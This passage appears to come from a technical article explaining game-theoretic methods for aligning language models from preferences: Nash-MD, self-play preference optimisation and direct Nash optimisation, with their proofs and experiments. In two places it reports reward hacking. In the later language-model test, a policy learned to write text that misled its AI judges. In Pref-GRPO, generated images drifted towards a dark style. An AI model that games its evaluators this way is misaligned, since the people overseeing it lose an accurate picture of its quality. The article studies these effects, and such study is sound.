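The mixture's win rate against itself is one half, so P(π_t^μ ≻ π_t^μ) = 1/2. Combining the two inequalities then reduces the win rates and KL corrections to a single term, η_t [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)]. This term can't be positive, because the equilibrium policy scores at least one half against any opponent in the regularised game. Dropping it gives the theorem. In ordinary mirror descent, the opponent and the anchor are different policies, so the win rate in the second inequality isn't one half and the terms don't reduce to this single term.

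If the learning rate stays constant, the errors accumulate to at most 2η/τ, and the theorem guarantees no more accuracy than that however long training lasts. Zhou and colleagues list the same error floor, up to constants, in their comparison of algorithms. To remove it, Munos and colleagues lower the learning rate over time, setting η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)). After T updates this gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

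The bound applies to the current policy, so a developer can use the final model and discard the earlier ones. But the bound is weak when τ is small, and developers need a small τ to come close to the original game. Making τ ten times smaller multiplies the number of updates needed by a hundred. A KL divergence of 0.01 keeps the probability of any set of responses within about seven percentage points of its equilibrium value. Guaranteeing that takes about 80,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and about eight million at τ = 0.01.

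Actual convergence can be much faster than the bound. In the A-B-C game with τ = 0.1, the uniform policy starts at a KL divergence of only 0.05 from the equilibrium, and the bound doesn't fall below this starting value until about 16,000 updates. With a constant learning rate of 1, the divergence falls below 0.001 within a few dozen updates, although the theorem's error floor for that rate is 20. The figure of eight million updates therefore reflects the limits of the proof, and researchers have since proved faster rates for other algorithms. All these figures also assume that every update uses the exact win rate of every response, which is impossible for a language model.

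### From a table to a neural network

Munos and colleagues call their neural version Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient, a method that adjusts a network's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. At each step the policy being trained writes a response y to a prompt, and an opponent policy writes a response y′ to the same prompt. The preference model compares the two, and the weights then move in the direction

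∇ log π(y | x) × [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))].

Moving along the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more likely, and the bracket determines the size and sign of the step. Suppose y wins with probability 0.7, the policy is already e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as the reference policy to write it, and τ = 0.008. The bracket is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.16, so training makes y more likely. If y won with probability 0.52, the bracket would be −0.02 and training would make y less likely, even though it wins more than half the time.

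Subtracting one half doesn't change the gradient on average, but it reduces the noise. Without it, sampling a response that lost 80% of the time would still push the policy to make that response more likely, and only many further samples would cancel this out. Other policy gradient methods often train an extra network to estimate a suitable baseline. Here one half is suitable because, by symmetry, a policy compared with itself wins half the time. If people could compare responses during training, their verdicts, recorded as 1 or 0, could replace the preference model's probability in the same formula. This would avoid any errors in the preference model, though people can rarely supply so many judgements.

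The opponent is again a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, but a separate setting, β, now determines the weight on the reference policy. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself (self-play). *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple form of self-play makes essentially the same updates as online IPO, a method usually written as a loss function. With β = 1 the opponent is the reference policy, and the goal of training is the best reply to it.

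Because of these changes, the theorem does not apply to Nash-MD-PG. Each Nash-MD update solves a small optimisation problem exactly, while Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step towards the solution and then changes the opponent. Zhou and colleagues object to algorithms with such nested problems because a network can solve each one only approximately, and the errors can accumulate. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that several gradient steps per opponent would be more faithful to Nash-MD, but argue that their version keeps the essential feature, which is that the policy improves against the mixture while staying near it.

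A fixed β also departs from the theory. In the theorem, the reference policy's weight in the mixture is 2/(t + 2), which falls below 0.125 after the first 15 updates and reaches 0.0002 by the ten-thousandth, so the opponent would be almost identical to the current policy for nearly all of a long run. If β stays fixed, even exact training misses the regularised equilibrium. The opponent settles at the equilibrium for a larger penalty, τ/(1 − β), and the policy settles at the best reply to that opponent. The opponent's effective penalty is only 14% larger than τ when β = 0.125, but twice as large when β = 0.5. Munos and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting β shrink towards zero.

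Nash-EMA-PG is closer to fictitious play. Instead of the mixture, the opponent is a network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the trained network's past weights, so recent versions count more than old ones. This requires storing only one extra set of weights. However, averaging networks' weights isn't the same as averaging the probabilities they assign to responses. Munos and colleagues treat the first as a rough approximation of the second, based on earlier work in deep learning.

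### Sampling from the mixture

Generating text from a geometric mixture of two policies is hard because computing its probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible response. With an ordinary average, one can pick a policy at random according to the weights and generate the whole response from it, but this doesn't work for a geometric mixture.

Munos and colleagues instead apply the mixture one token at a time. At each position, both networks compute a raw score for every possible next token. The algorithm averages the two scores with weights 1 − β and β, turns the averages into probabilities and samples a token. It adds that token to the text, and both networks continue from there.

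Mixing the policies token by token only approximates the theorem's geometric mixture of whole responses. Suppose that two policies each start a response with X or Y, with equal probability. After X, they agree on how to continue. After Y, there are two possible continuations; one policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 1/2, mixing token by token gives X and Y 50% each. The geometric mixture of whole responses gives X 62.5% and Y 37.5%, because it favours openings after which the policies agree. Token-by-token mixing doesn't, because it sets each token's probabilities without accounting for later tokens. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

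Sampling from two networks is also slow. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their experiments on a language model with four billion parameters because they estimated that the available implementation would take around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. They identified sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck. They did test Nash-MD with a small network on an artificial game where they could measure the distance from equilibrium. That distance did not fall steadily during training for Nash-MD or any other existing method they tried, and their own method came closer to the equilibrium.

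### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the neural algorithms in 2023 on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts that people had summarised. The preference model had three billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. Its predictions matched the human verdict on about 78% of high-confidence test comparisons, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. The policies were smaller networks from the same T5X family. All started from one model fine-tuned on good summaries, which also served as the reference policy. Training lasted 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008. For a tabular policy, the theorem would guarantee only a KL divergence below 12.5 after that many updates, which is a weak bound even before accounting for the changes made for neural networks.

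PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google language model, judged the finished policies. Each win rate comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| β | Win rate against starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
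| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (best reply to starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Large values of β clearly did badly. Munos and colleagues conclude that playing against a mixture works better than playing against the current policy or the starting model alone, but the evidence that it beats self-play is weaker. Performance doesn't change smoothly with β, and the model trained at 0.25 did eight points worse against RLHF than the one at 0.125. The margin of error is too small to explain that drop, so some of it probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Only one model was trained per setting, so chance could also explain part of the lead at 0.125.

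The model with β = 1 was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any of the models trained against other opponents. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit flaws in the preference model. But such exploitation should have helped it under the regularised preference used in training, and there too it scored only 93.3% against the starting model, compared with 98.1% for self-play. A more likely reason is that its opponent was too weak. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison, the preference model scores good and excellent summaries almost the same, so training has little signal for improving the policy further. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps the comparisons informative, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

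The same measurements show that self-play had not reached the regularised equilibrium. No policy can score more than 50% against that equilibrium, but the model with β = 0.125 scored 54.7% (±3.2 points) against the self-play model. Nash-EMA-PG did no better than self-play overall. At its two settings, its final policies won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons with RLHF, and the policies with averaged weights won 47.7% and 51.0%.

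With PaLM 2 as the judge, the model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models, and the few apparent cycles among the lower-ranked models were within the margin of error. The experiment therefore does not show whether Nash-MD handles cyclic preferences better than a reward score does.

The 59.8% win rate also does not establish that the game-based approach is better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues write that it is "difficult to establish a fair comparison" because one method learns from a preference model and the other from a reward model. The preference model was slightly more accurate, which might account for some of the difference. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods, without tuning each one, and describe the experiment as an illustration that the approach can work in practice. Zeng and colleagues quote the figure in their 2026 tutorial without this caveat.

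## Why can minimax training use one model playing against itself?

Finding the equilibrium of a two-player game normally requires training two policies. Nash-MD trains only one, because its opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, but its proof applies only to that update. Swamy and colleagues give a more general reason why one policy is enough. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), works with any no-regret learner, a large family of algorithms, and requires neither a reference policy nor a KL penalty.

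### Two models in a duel

The older approach, duelling, trains two policies against each other. In each round, both produce an answer, an annotator picks the better one, and each policy learns to do better against the other's current version. Dudík and colleagues' simplest algorithm works this way and provably finds the equilibrium for small problems.

Duelling with large networks takes a lot of memory and compute, because a developer has to keep two models in memory and train both. Training is also unstable, as it is for generative adversarial networks, which train in a similar way by learning to produce images that fool a second network. If one policy gets ahead, it wins nearly every comparison, and neither policy then learns much from the results. Swamy and colleagues suspect that these problems explain why duelling is rarely used in practice.

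### No-regret learning

A no-regret learner chooses a policy π_t in each round t and only then finds out how well every other policy would have done. Its regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best single policy, used in every round, would have outscored it. In the preference game, against opponents π′_t, this is

Reg(T) = max over π of Σ P(π ≻ π′_t) − Σ P(π_t ≻ π′_t),

where both sums run over the T rounds. The learner has no regret if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. It may lose many rounds along the way. It only has to do as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

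In the A-B-C game, a policy that always answers A and plays against itself for 100 rounds scores 50. Always answering C against the same opponents would have scored 60, so the regret is 10. The regret grows by 0.1 per round, and therefore repeating one answer is not a no-regret strategy. Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, is a no-regret algorithm. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of that response's scaled win rate, which is a mirror descent step. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is also no-regret.

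### Why the second player is redundant

Suppose that both players in a duel start from the same policy and use the same no-regret algorithm.

1. Player one's payoff for a response y is its win rate against player two's policy, P(y ≻ π′_t). Player two's payoff for the same response is 1 − P(π_t ≻ y), which equals P(y ≻ π_t) by antisymmetry.
2. In the first round the two policies are identical, so each response has the same payoff for both players.
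3. The same algorithm with the same payoffs produces the same new policy for both players.
4. The second round therefore also begins with identical policies, and the argument repeats for every later round.

If the algorithm makes random choices, both copies can share the same random numbers. The second player always duplicates the first, so a developer can delete it and let the first policy play against itself. The first step of this argument requires antisymmetry, so the argument fails for a judge with uncorrected position bias.

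The same symmetry shows how close self-play comes to the equilibrium. A policy playing against itself scores exactly one half in every round, so

Reg(T) = max over π of Σ P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2.

Now let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of the policies π_1 to π_T at random and uses it for the whole response. A rival's win rate against π̄ is its average win rate against those T policies. Dividing the equation by T therefore gives

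Reg(T)/T = max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2.

The right-hand side is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against π̄ exceeds one half. Exploitability is twice that, 2·Reg(T)/T, so Swamy and colleagues call π̄ a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. A no-regret learner drives exploitability to zero. For the policy that always answers A, the formula gives 2 × 10/100 = 0.2, the same exploitability as before.

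The guarantee covers the average policy, not the latest one. For example, a run could answer A in a third of the rounds, B in a sixth and C in half. Its average would be the equilibrium of the A-B-C game, even though a rival could beat the policy from any single round. This matters because developers usually want to deploy one network. Swamy and colleagues point to an "optimistic" variant of mirror descent for those who need the latest policy to converge.

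### How many rounds it takes

When Hedge runs for T rounds with n possible responses, Swamy and colleagues' bound limits the average policy's exploitability, measured in win rates, to 4√(log n / T). Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 in the A-B-C game takes about 176,000 rounds. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^500 responses of 500 tokens, a number whose logarithm is about 5,800. Guaranteeing even 0.1 then takes about nine million rounds, and each round requires the exact win rate of every possible response.

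Swamy and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for learners that receive much less information. In each round the learner samples two options from its own policy and observes only the comparison between them. With finitely many policies, exploitability still falls roughly as 1/√T.

Swamy and colleagues show that Hedge converges faster when one policy is clearly the best. Their gap condition requires that the best policy π* has a win rate above 1/2 + Δ/2 against every other policy, for some margin Δ, and that the win rates among the other policies all lie between 1/2 − Δ/2 and 1/2 + Δ/2. Exploitability then falls roughly as 1/T over T rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the bound almost a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in general.

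The proof compares π* with its rivals against each opponent. π* ties with itself, while every rival loses to it by at least the margin. π* also does at least as well as its rivals against any other opponent, by the second part of the condition. So π* gains on its rivals whenever the policy uses it, and Hedge shrinks their probabilities exponentially as that lead grows. This happens faster the more often the policy uses π*.

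The condition excludes some simple cases. If three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2 and 0, the first beats the second 73% of the time, and the second beats the third 88% of the time. The first response is clearly the best, yet the second part of the condition fails. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of policies, so it offers no useful guarantee for a language model.

### A reward that changes with the policy

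SPO can also be described as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward for a response is its win rate against the current policy. In round t, this reward is r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t). The learner takes a small step towards responses with higher rewards, which changes the policy and therefore the rewards in the next round.

In the A-B-C game, A has the highest reward against a uniform policy. If the policy always chooses A, the rewards become 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, so training then shifts the policy towards C. At equilibrium all three rewards are equal, so training leaves the policy unchanged.

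Swamy and colleagues compare self-play to a curriculum, because the opponent improves along with the learner. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the policy being trained, which prevents the mismatch in strength that can stall training between two separate models. Some instability remains, because the target still changes at every step.

### The practical algorithm

Swamy and colleagues designed their working version for control tasks, in which a policy steers a simulated body through a series of time steps. A complete record of one attempt is called a trajectory. The algorithm keeps a queue of recent trajectories, usually 10 to 100, and fills it at the start with attempts by the initial policy. It then repeats four operations:

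1. Run the current policy once to get a new trajectory.
2. Compare this trajectory with every trajectory in the queue. The share of comparisons it wins is its reward.
3. Divide the reward equally among the time steps and pass the result to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy.
4. Add the new trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest one.

At the end, the developer keeps the version of the policy that does best on validation data. This also departs from the theorem, which is about the average of all versions.

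The queue saves work because each update requires only one new attempt. The queued attempts come from slightly older policies, so the opponent is only approximately the current policy. Dividing the reward equally assigns credit crudely, since a clumsy move in a winning attempt gets as much as a good one. But the rewards still add up to the same total, so the best policies are unchanged, and Swamy and colleagues found that dividing the reward this way made learning significantly faster.

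Human annotators can't answer after every attempt, so Swamy and colleagues let the developer freeze the policy, collect a batch of pairs and have them labelled together. The theoretical guarantee still holds as long as the batch size grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds.

### Experiments on control tasks

The baseline in these experiments was stronger than the usual RLHF recipe because it kept updating its Bradley–Terry reward model on new comparisons while the policy trained. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithms and policy networks, and both could request new comparisons throughout training.

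In the small cyclic game described earlier, SPO found the minimax winner and the reward-based policy usually didn't. The game has three options, and each of three groups of people has an opinion about only one pair of them. If half of the people prefer A to B, a third prefer B to C, and a sixth prefer C to A, the minimax winner is A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Each option's probability equals the share of people who have no opinion about it. The test ran for 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000 and measured the average choice over the whole run, which is the quantity the theorem covers. Updating the baseline's reward model more often might have helped in theory, but it made training unstable.

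In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot walks across a flat surface. The preference function compared the robot's final positions in two trajectories. Most of the weight was on direction, and a trajectory lost on direction to any other that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The rest was on distance from the starting point, up to a threshold of 10. No direction is best under this rule, so by symmetry the minimax winner should use all of them equally. During training, the robot's final position swept around in full circles, at an average distance close to the threshold.

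This agrees with the theorem, because the average over training covered every direction. But it also means the policy kept switching to the direction that beat its recent attempts, so a rival could probably have beaten any single version by going one slice further. Swamy and colleagues couldn't calculate the exact minimax winner for this task, so the evidence is only qualitative.

Another set of tasks suited the reward-based baseline well, because each task had a hidden reward and the annotator always preferred the trajectory with the higher total. SPO generally learned as fast as the baseline or faster, and it used about 1 million comparisons, while the baseline used 2.5 million. Swamy and colleagues hadn't tuned either method to save comparisons, so the difference in the number of comparisons is less informative than it looks.

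Random label errors put SPO behind the baseline on some of these tasks. SPO reduces their effect only by averaging over the queue. If 20% of labels are wrong, a trajectory that would win 90% of its comparisons under correct labels wins 74% on average, and with a queue of 100 the measured figure still varies by about four percentage points. A reward model, by contrast, can pool labels from many trajectories. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap, but they didn't test one.

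In the last set of tasks, the goal was to earn as much total reward as possible while earning no more than a fixed limit in the final quarter of the attempt. A policy that earns at a constant rate can reach a total of at most four times the limit. To do better, a policy has to earn faster early on and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, while the baseline often struggled to.

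Researchers call such preferences non-Markovian, because the value of an action depends on more than the current state. The baseline's reward model scored each step from its state and action alone, so it couldn't express the rule. A reward model that scored complete trajectories could have expressed it, because the rule contains no cycles. Reward models for language usually score the complete response, so this advantage of SPO probably doesn't carry over to text.

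### What changes with prompts

Swamy and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. They write down the update for a policy that answers prompts,

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t | x)),

up to the scaling of η, and leave practical approximations to later work. It resembles the Nash-MD update, except that the current policy replaces the mixture both as the opponent and as the starting point of the step.

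The queue doesn't work for language models because their responses answer different prompts. An answer to a question about tax law can't be compared with a poem written for the previous prompt. In the control experiments, any two trajectories were comparable because every attempt was at the same task. A language model instead has to write at least two responses to each prompt, and each response is rewarded with its average win rate against the others.

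This can take a lot of compute. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on more efficient reward models, notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses need 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge has to read each pair in both orders.

*REBEL* (2024), which Swamy co-wrote, explains how to combine this version of SPO with a different learning algorithm, which fits the difference in reward between two responses by least squares. Munos and colleagues had already tried something close to SPO in their summarisation experiment. Their self-play setting used the same kind of reward with an added KL penalty, and it performed about as well as RLHF. SPPO, the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, shares SPO's full name but uses a different loss function, so its results are not direct evidence about SPO.

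### A later test on a language model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of the reward, although it doesn't use the name SPO. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Each response's reward was its average win rate against the rest of its group, as in SPO's version for prompts.

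The annotators were two versions of Qwen3-8B, another open-weight model, both trained to reproduce the verdicts of the much larger gpt-oss-120b. One gave its verdict immediately and matched the larger model on 90.0% of test comparisons, while the other reasoned first and matched it on 94.8%. Training with the first annotator led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy improved by the annotator's verdicts but not by those of gpt-oss-120b, which the annotator was supposed to represent.

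gpt-oss-120b rated the policy trained with the reasoning annotator very highly. The policy also scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, and 86.2% on the part with hard prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The small model had learned to write text that misled the judges, rather than becoming as capable as o3. This worked on both GPT-4.1 and the model it had trained against.

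The experiment therefore shows that the SPO reward can train a language model to win comparisons, but not that its answers get better. It also does not isolate the effect of self-play, because the run it is compared with differed in the size of the judge as well as in the kind of reward. In that run, a policy trained on single scores from a smaller reasoning judge misled the judges too, and reached 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Training with comparisons took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues did not run anything larger.

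### Is it still the same game?

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO still trains the model to play SPO's game when the reward is a win rate within the group, even though GRPO was designed for rewards that each response earns independently. The paper analyses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike the version Liu and colleagues used, doesn't also divide by the standard deviation. One response's win is another's loss, so the average win rate in every group is one half, and subtracting this constant doesn't change the expected update.

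The subtraction matters when the developer adds another reward, such as a length penalty. For a group of K responses, it multiplies the weight of win rates relative to that reward by K/(K − 1), which is a 14% increase with eight responses and a doubling with two.

Training on win rates doesn't move a policy towards a higher average reward, because the average win rate can't rise. Gao and colleagues describe this part of the update as a rotational field, which isn't the gradient of any objective. It can move a policy in a loop, as happened to the robot in the Ant task.

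Win rates may still be useful when preferences have no cycles. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) applied them to text-to-image models. In one experiment, it rewarded each image for the share of its group that it outscored under an existing reward model. Comparisons built from scores can't contain cycles, yet using win rates instead of the raw scores substantially reduced a form of reward hacking in which the images drifted towards a dark style. This is probably because an image with an inflated score gains nothing beyond first place in its group. However, the method also gives a trivial lead the same reward as a large one.

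Some developers keep the comparisons but give up self-play. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, also used GRPO with pairwise verdicts, but compared each response with an anchor response rather than with the rest of its group. It used verdicts because single scores had squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range. With an anchor, each response needs only one comparison, so the number of comparisons no longer grows with the square of the group size. But the policy then learns the best reply to the anchor, which may be far from the equilibrium, and a weak anchor soon stops providing a useful signal.

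## How does direct Nash optimisation turn the game into contrastive training?

SPO's update requires the exact win rate of every possible response. Reinforcement learning can approximate this update, but it needs new samples after every small change to the policy. Rosset and colleagues' direct Nash optimisation (DNO) keeps the update but carries it out in rounds with a DPO-like loss. In each round the developer generates a large batch of responses, compares them, and trains on the resulting pairs while the opponent stays fixed.

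### From the update to a loss

As in SPO, the reward in round t is the win rate against the current policy:

r_t(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y′ ~ π_t(· | x).

The next policy should beat π_t without moving too far from it. The policy that maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_t) is

π*_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) exp(r_t(x, y)/β) / Z_t(x),

where Z_t(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rosset and colleagues call this policy the soft policy iteration target. It is SPO's update with a step size of 1/β, so a larger β means a smaller step.

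As in the derivation of DPO, Z_t(x) cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

β log[π*_{t+1}(y₁ | x) / π_t(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*_{t+1}(y₂ | x) / π_t(y₂ | x)] = r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂).

The right-hand side is the difference between two win rates, which the developer can estimate. The left-hand side compares how much the update raises the log-probability of each response. Training can therefore adjust a network π until the two sides agree on many pairs of responses. Write Δ_π for the left-hand side with π in place of the target, and Δ_t for the right-hand side. DNO turns both into probabilities with the logistic function σ and minimises the cross-entropy between them:

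loss = −σ(Δ_t) log σ(Δ_π) − σ(−Δ_t) log σ(−Δ_π).

The loss for each pair is lowest when Δ_π = Δ_t. The DPO loss is the special case where σ(Δ_t) = 1, so the label indicates only which response won.

In the A-B-C game, A has a win rate of 0.567 against a uniform policy, while B and C each have 0.467. With β = 1, the label for A against B is σ(0.1) = 0.525, and the loss is lowest when A is e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as likely as B. The same holds for A and C, while B and C stay equally likely. The new policy is 35.6% A, 32.2% B and 32.2% C, the same as after the first Nash-MD update. If the labels for A against B and C were one instead of 0.525, the loss would keep falling as A became more likely relative to them, and the policy would approach always choosing A.

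The win-rate difference between two responses doesn't depend on who wrote them, so training pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model, without changing the target. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to learn from the policy's own samples.

### What the theory guarantees

If every round reached its target exactly, DNO would be the same algorithm as SPO, and the average of all the policies would converge to the equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues also describe a version that uses Nash-MD's mixture with the reference policy, so that the latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. Their experiments use the version without the mixture.

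Each exact round also produces a policy that beats its predecessor. On the objective P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_t), the current policy scores one half, because it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The target maximises this objective, so it scores at least as much:

P(π*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π*_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. In the example, the new policy beats the uniform one 50.2% of the time. However, a policy can beat the previous one without getting closer to the equilibrium, because with cyclic preferences a series of improvements can lead back to the starting policy. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the inequality also does not imply that benchmark scores will rise in every round. Nor does it imply that the policy will overtake a fixed teacher.

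A real network only approximates the target, and Theorem 1 of Rosset and colleagues bounds the error in a single round:

E[TV(π_{t+1}, π*_{t+1})²] ≤ O(C_t R² log(|Π|/δ) / N).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of responses. N is the number of training pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Halving the bound on the distance takes four times as many pairs.

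The theorem assumes that the network can represent the target exactly and that no log-probability changes by more than R in a round. C_t measures coverage by comparing the network's errors on responses in the old pairs with its errors on responses the new policies would generate. It is large when training provides little information about the new policies' responses. Rosset and colleagues conclude that developers should sample pairs from policies close to the target, and the current policy is a convenient choice.

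Neither exact representation nor good coverage is certain for a neural network. The theorem also covers only one round. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds to add to SPO's bound, but they don't prove it.

### The practical algorithm

The version that developers can run is called DNO-Prct. One round goes as follows:

1. Take prompts that no earlier round has used, and get an answer to each from a stronger model, the teacher.
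2. Sample several answers per prompt from the current policy, usually five.
3. Show the policy's answers and the teacher's answer to the annotator in one query. The annotator rates each from 0 to 6 on a rubric that adds points for relevance, completeness, correctness and concision.
4. Form pairs. The preferred answer must score at least 5 and the other at least two points less. If the policy wrote the preferred answer, a one-point lead is enough.
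5. Add old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% of those from the round before, and so on. This step is called look-back.
6. Train for at most one pass over the pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy π_t as the reference. The result is π_{t+1}.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

Suppose the policy's five answers to a prompt score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the teacher's scores 6. The teacher's answer and the two answers that scored 5 each beat the three lowest, which makes nine pairs. If the teacher's answer had scored 4, the policy's two best answers would each have beaten both it and the three lowest, which makes eight pairs. Two of those pairs would train the policy to prefer its own answer to the teacher's.

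### How much of the game is left?

DNO-Prct uses GPT-4's ratings instead of calculating win rates, and pairs built from ratings can't contain a cycle. Rosset and colleagues defend the ratings as a "best-effort general preference model" because GPT-4 rates all the answers side by side, so an answer's rating may depend on its competitors. This defence is reasonable for ratings from different queries, but each prompt gets only one query per round, so its pairs in that round still can't contain a cycle.

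The labels also differ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so σ(Δ_t) cannot exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but the DPO loss uses a label of 1. To justify this, Rosset and colleagues multiply the win rates and β by the same constant c. The target stays the same, because it depends only on r_t/β, but the labels move closer to 0 or 1. With c = 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives a label of σ(5) = 0.993. A small difference would need a much larger c, which weakens the bound in Theorem 1. Keeping only pairs with a large margin is meant to avoid the need for such a large c.

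Tsai and colleagues object that a two-point lead on a rubric doesn't correspond to a known difference in win rate, since an answer rated 6 might beat one rated 4 nearly always or only slightly more than half the time. They suggest testing the rescaling argument by varying β at a fixed margin, which neither team has done.

Other steps add smaller discrepancies. Five samples cover little of what a policy might write, and the policy that produced them becomes more outdated as the round's training proceeds. The look-back pairs keep their old ratings, although the theory would require new win rates against the current policy. In the re-implementation, the teacher's answer always came last in the query, so any position bias affected it consistently. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or numbered them inconsistently, and Tsai and colleagues discarded replies without one score per answer.

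The number of rounds is a larger problem for the guarantee. SPO's general bound requires millions of rounds, but DNO-Prct runs for three or six and returns one selected policy instead of the average that the theorem covers. Tsai and colleagues therefore say the guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure.

The resulting method closely resembles iterative DPO, in which a developer alternates between collecting new comparisons and running DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, makes the same comparison (2024), and Rosset and colleagues agree that their practical method can be described this way. They conclude, more optimistically, that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium for any preferences. The training pairs would have to reflect win rates, including cyclic ones, which ratings can't represent.

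The game still shapes the sequence of rounds, because in each round the policy competes with new samples from itself and gets a new reference policy. Guo and colleagues' online DPO (2024) instead collects one pair per prompt for each small batch and keeps the original reference throughout. Resetting the reference limits how far the policy moves within a round, but not how far the final model can move from the original.

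### The 2024 experiments

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and split them into three parts, one for each round. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher's answers and rated all the candidates.

GPT-4 Turbo also judged the results. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, it compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. Because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if length had no effect on the judgements.

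| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 |
| DPO on the existing dataset | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 |
| DNO, ten times as many prompts, six rounds | 33.1% | 34.4% | 2,683 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase from 7% to 33% after controlling for length, but the 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. Its length-controlled win rate was 10.8%. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning, without any comparisons, raised that to 15.9%, so simpler training could achieve part of the improvement. At the time, 33% was still the best result for a model of this size, and it was higher than the results for Mistral Large and an older GPT-4.

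The models improved much less on other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the six-round model got 6.97, compared with 6.88 at the start. The three-round model did better, at 7.48. Its average on six reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. Rosset and colleagues note that the training data weren't designed for these tests, but a nine-point drop is substantial.

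The experiment with a variant called DNO-Lookahead comes closest to isolating the effect of the rounds. In this variant, the pairs from all three rounds were pooled and shuffled, and the original model was trained on them in one pass. Its length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, four points below normal DNO, so the order of training probably mattered. On MT-Bench, though, it scored 7.70, higher than normal DNO.

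Average answer length rose from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues regard the spike as wasted optimisation towards a spurious signal. Each of the large run's six rounds cost about $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for GPT-4's ratings, while training was the cheapest step.

### An independent re-implementation

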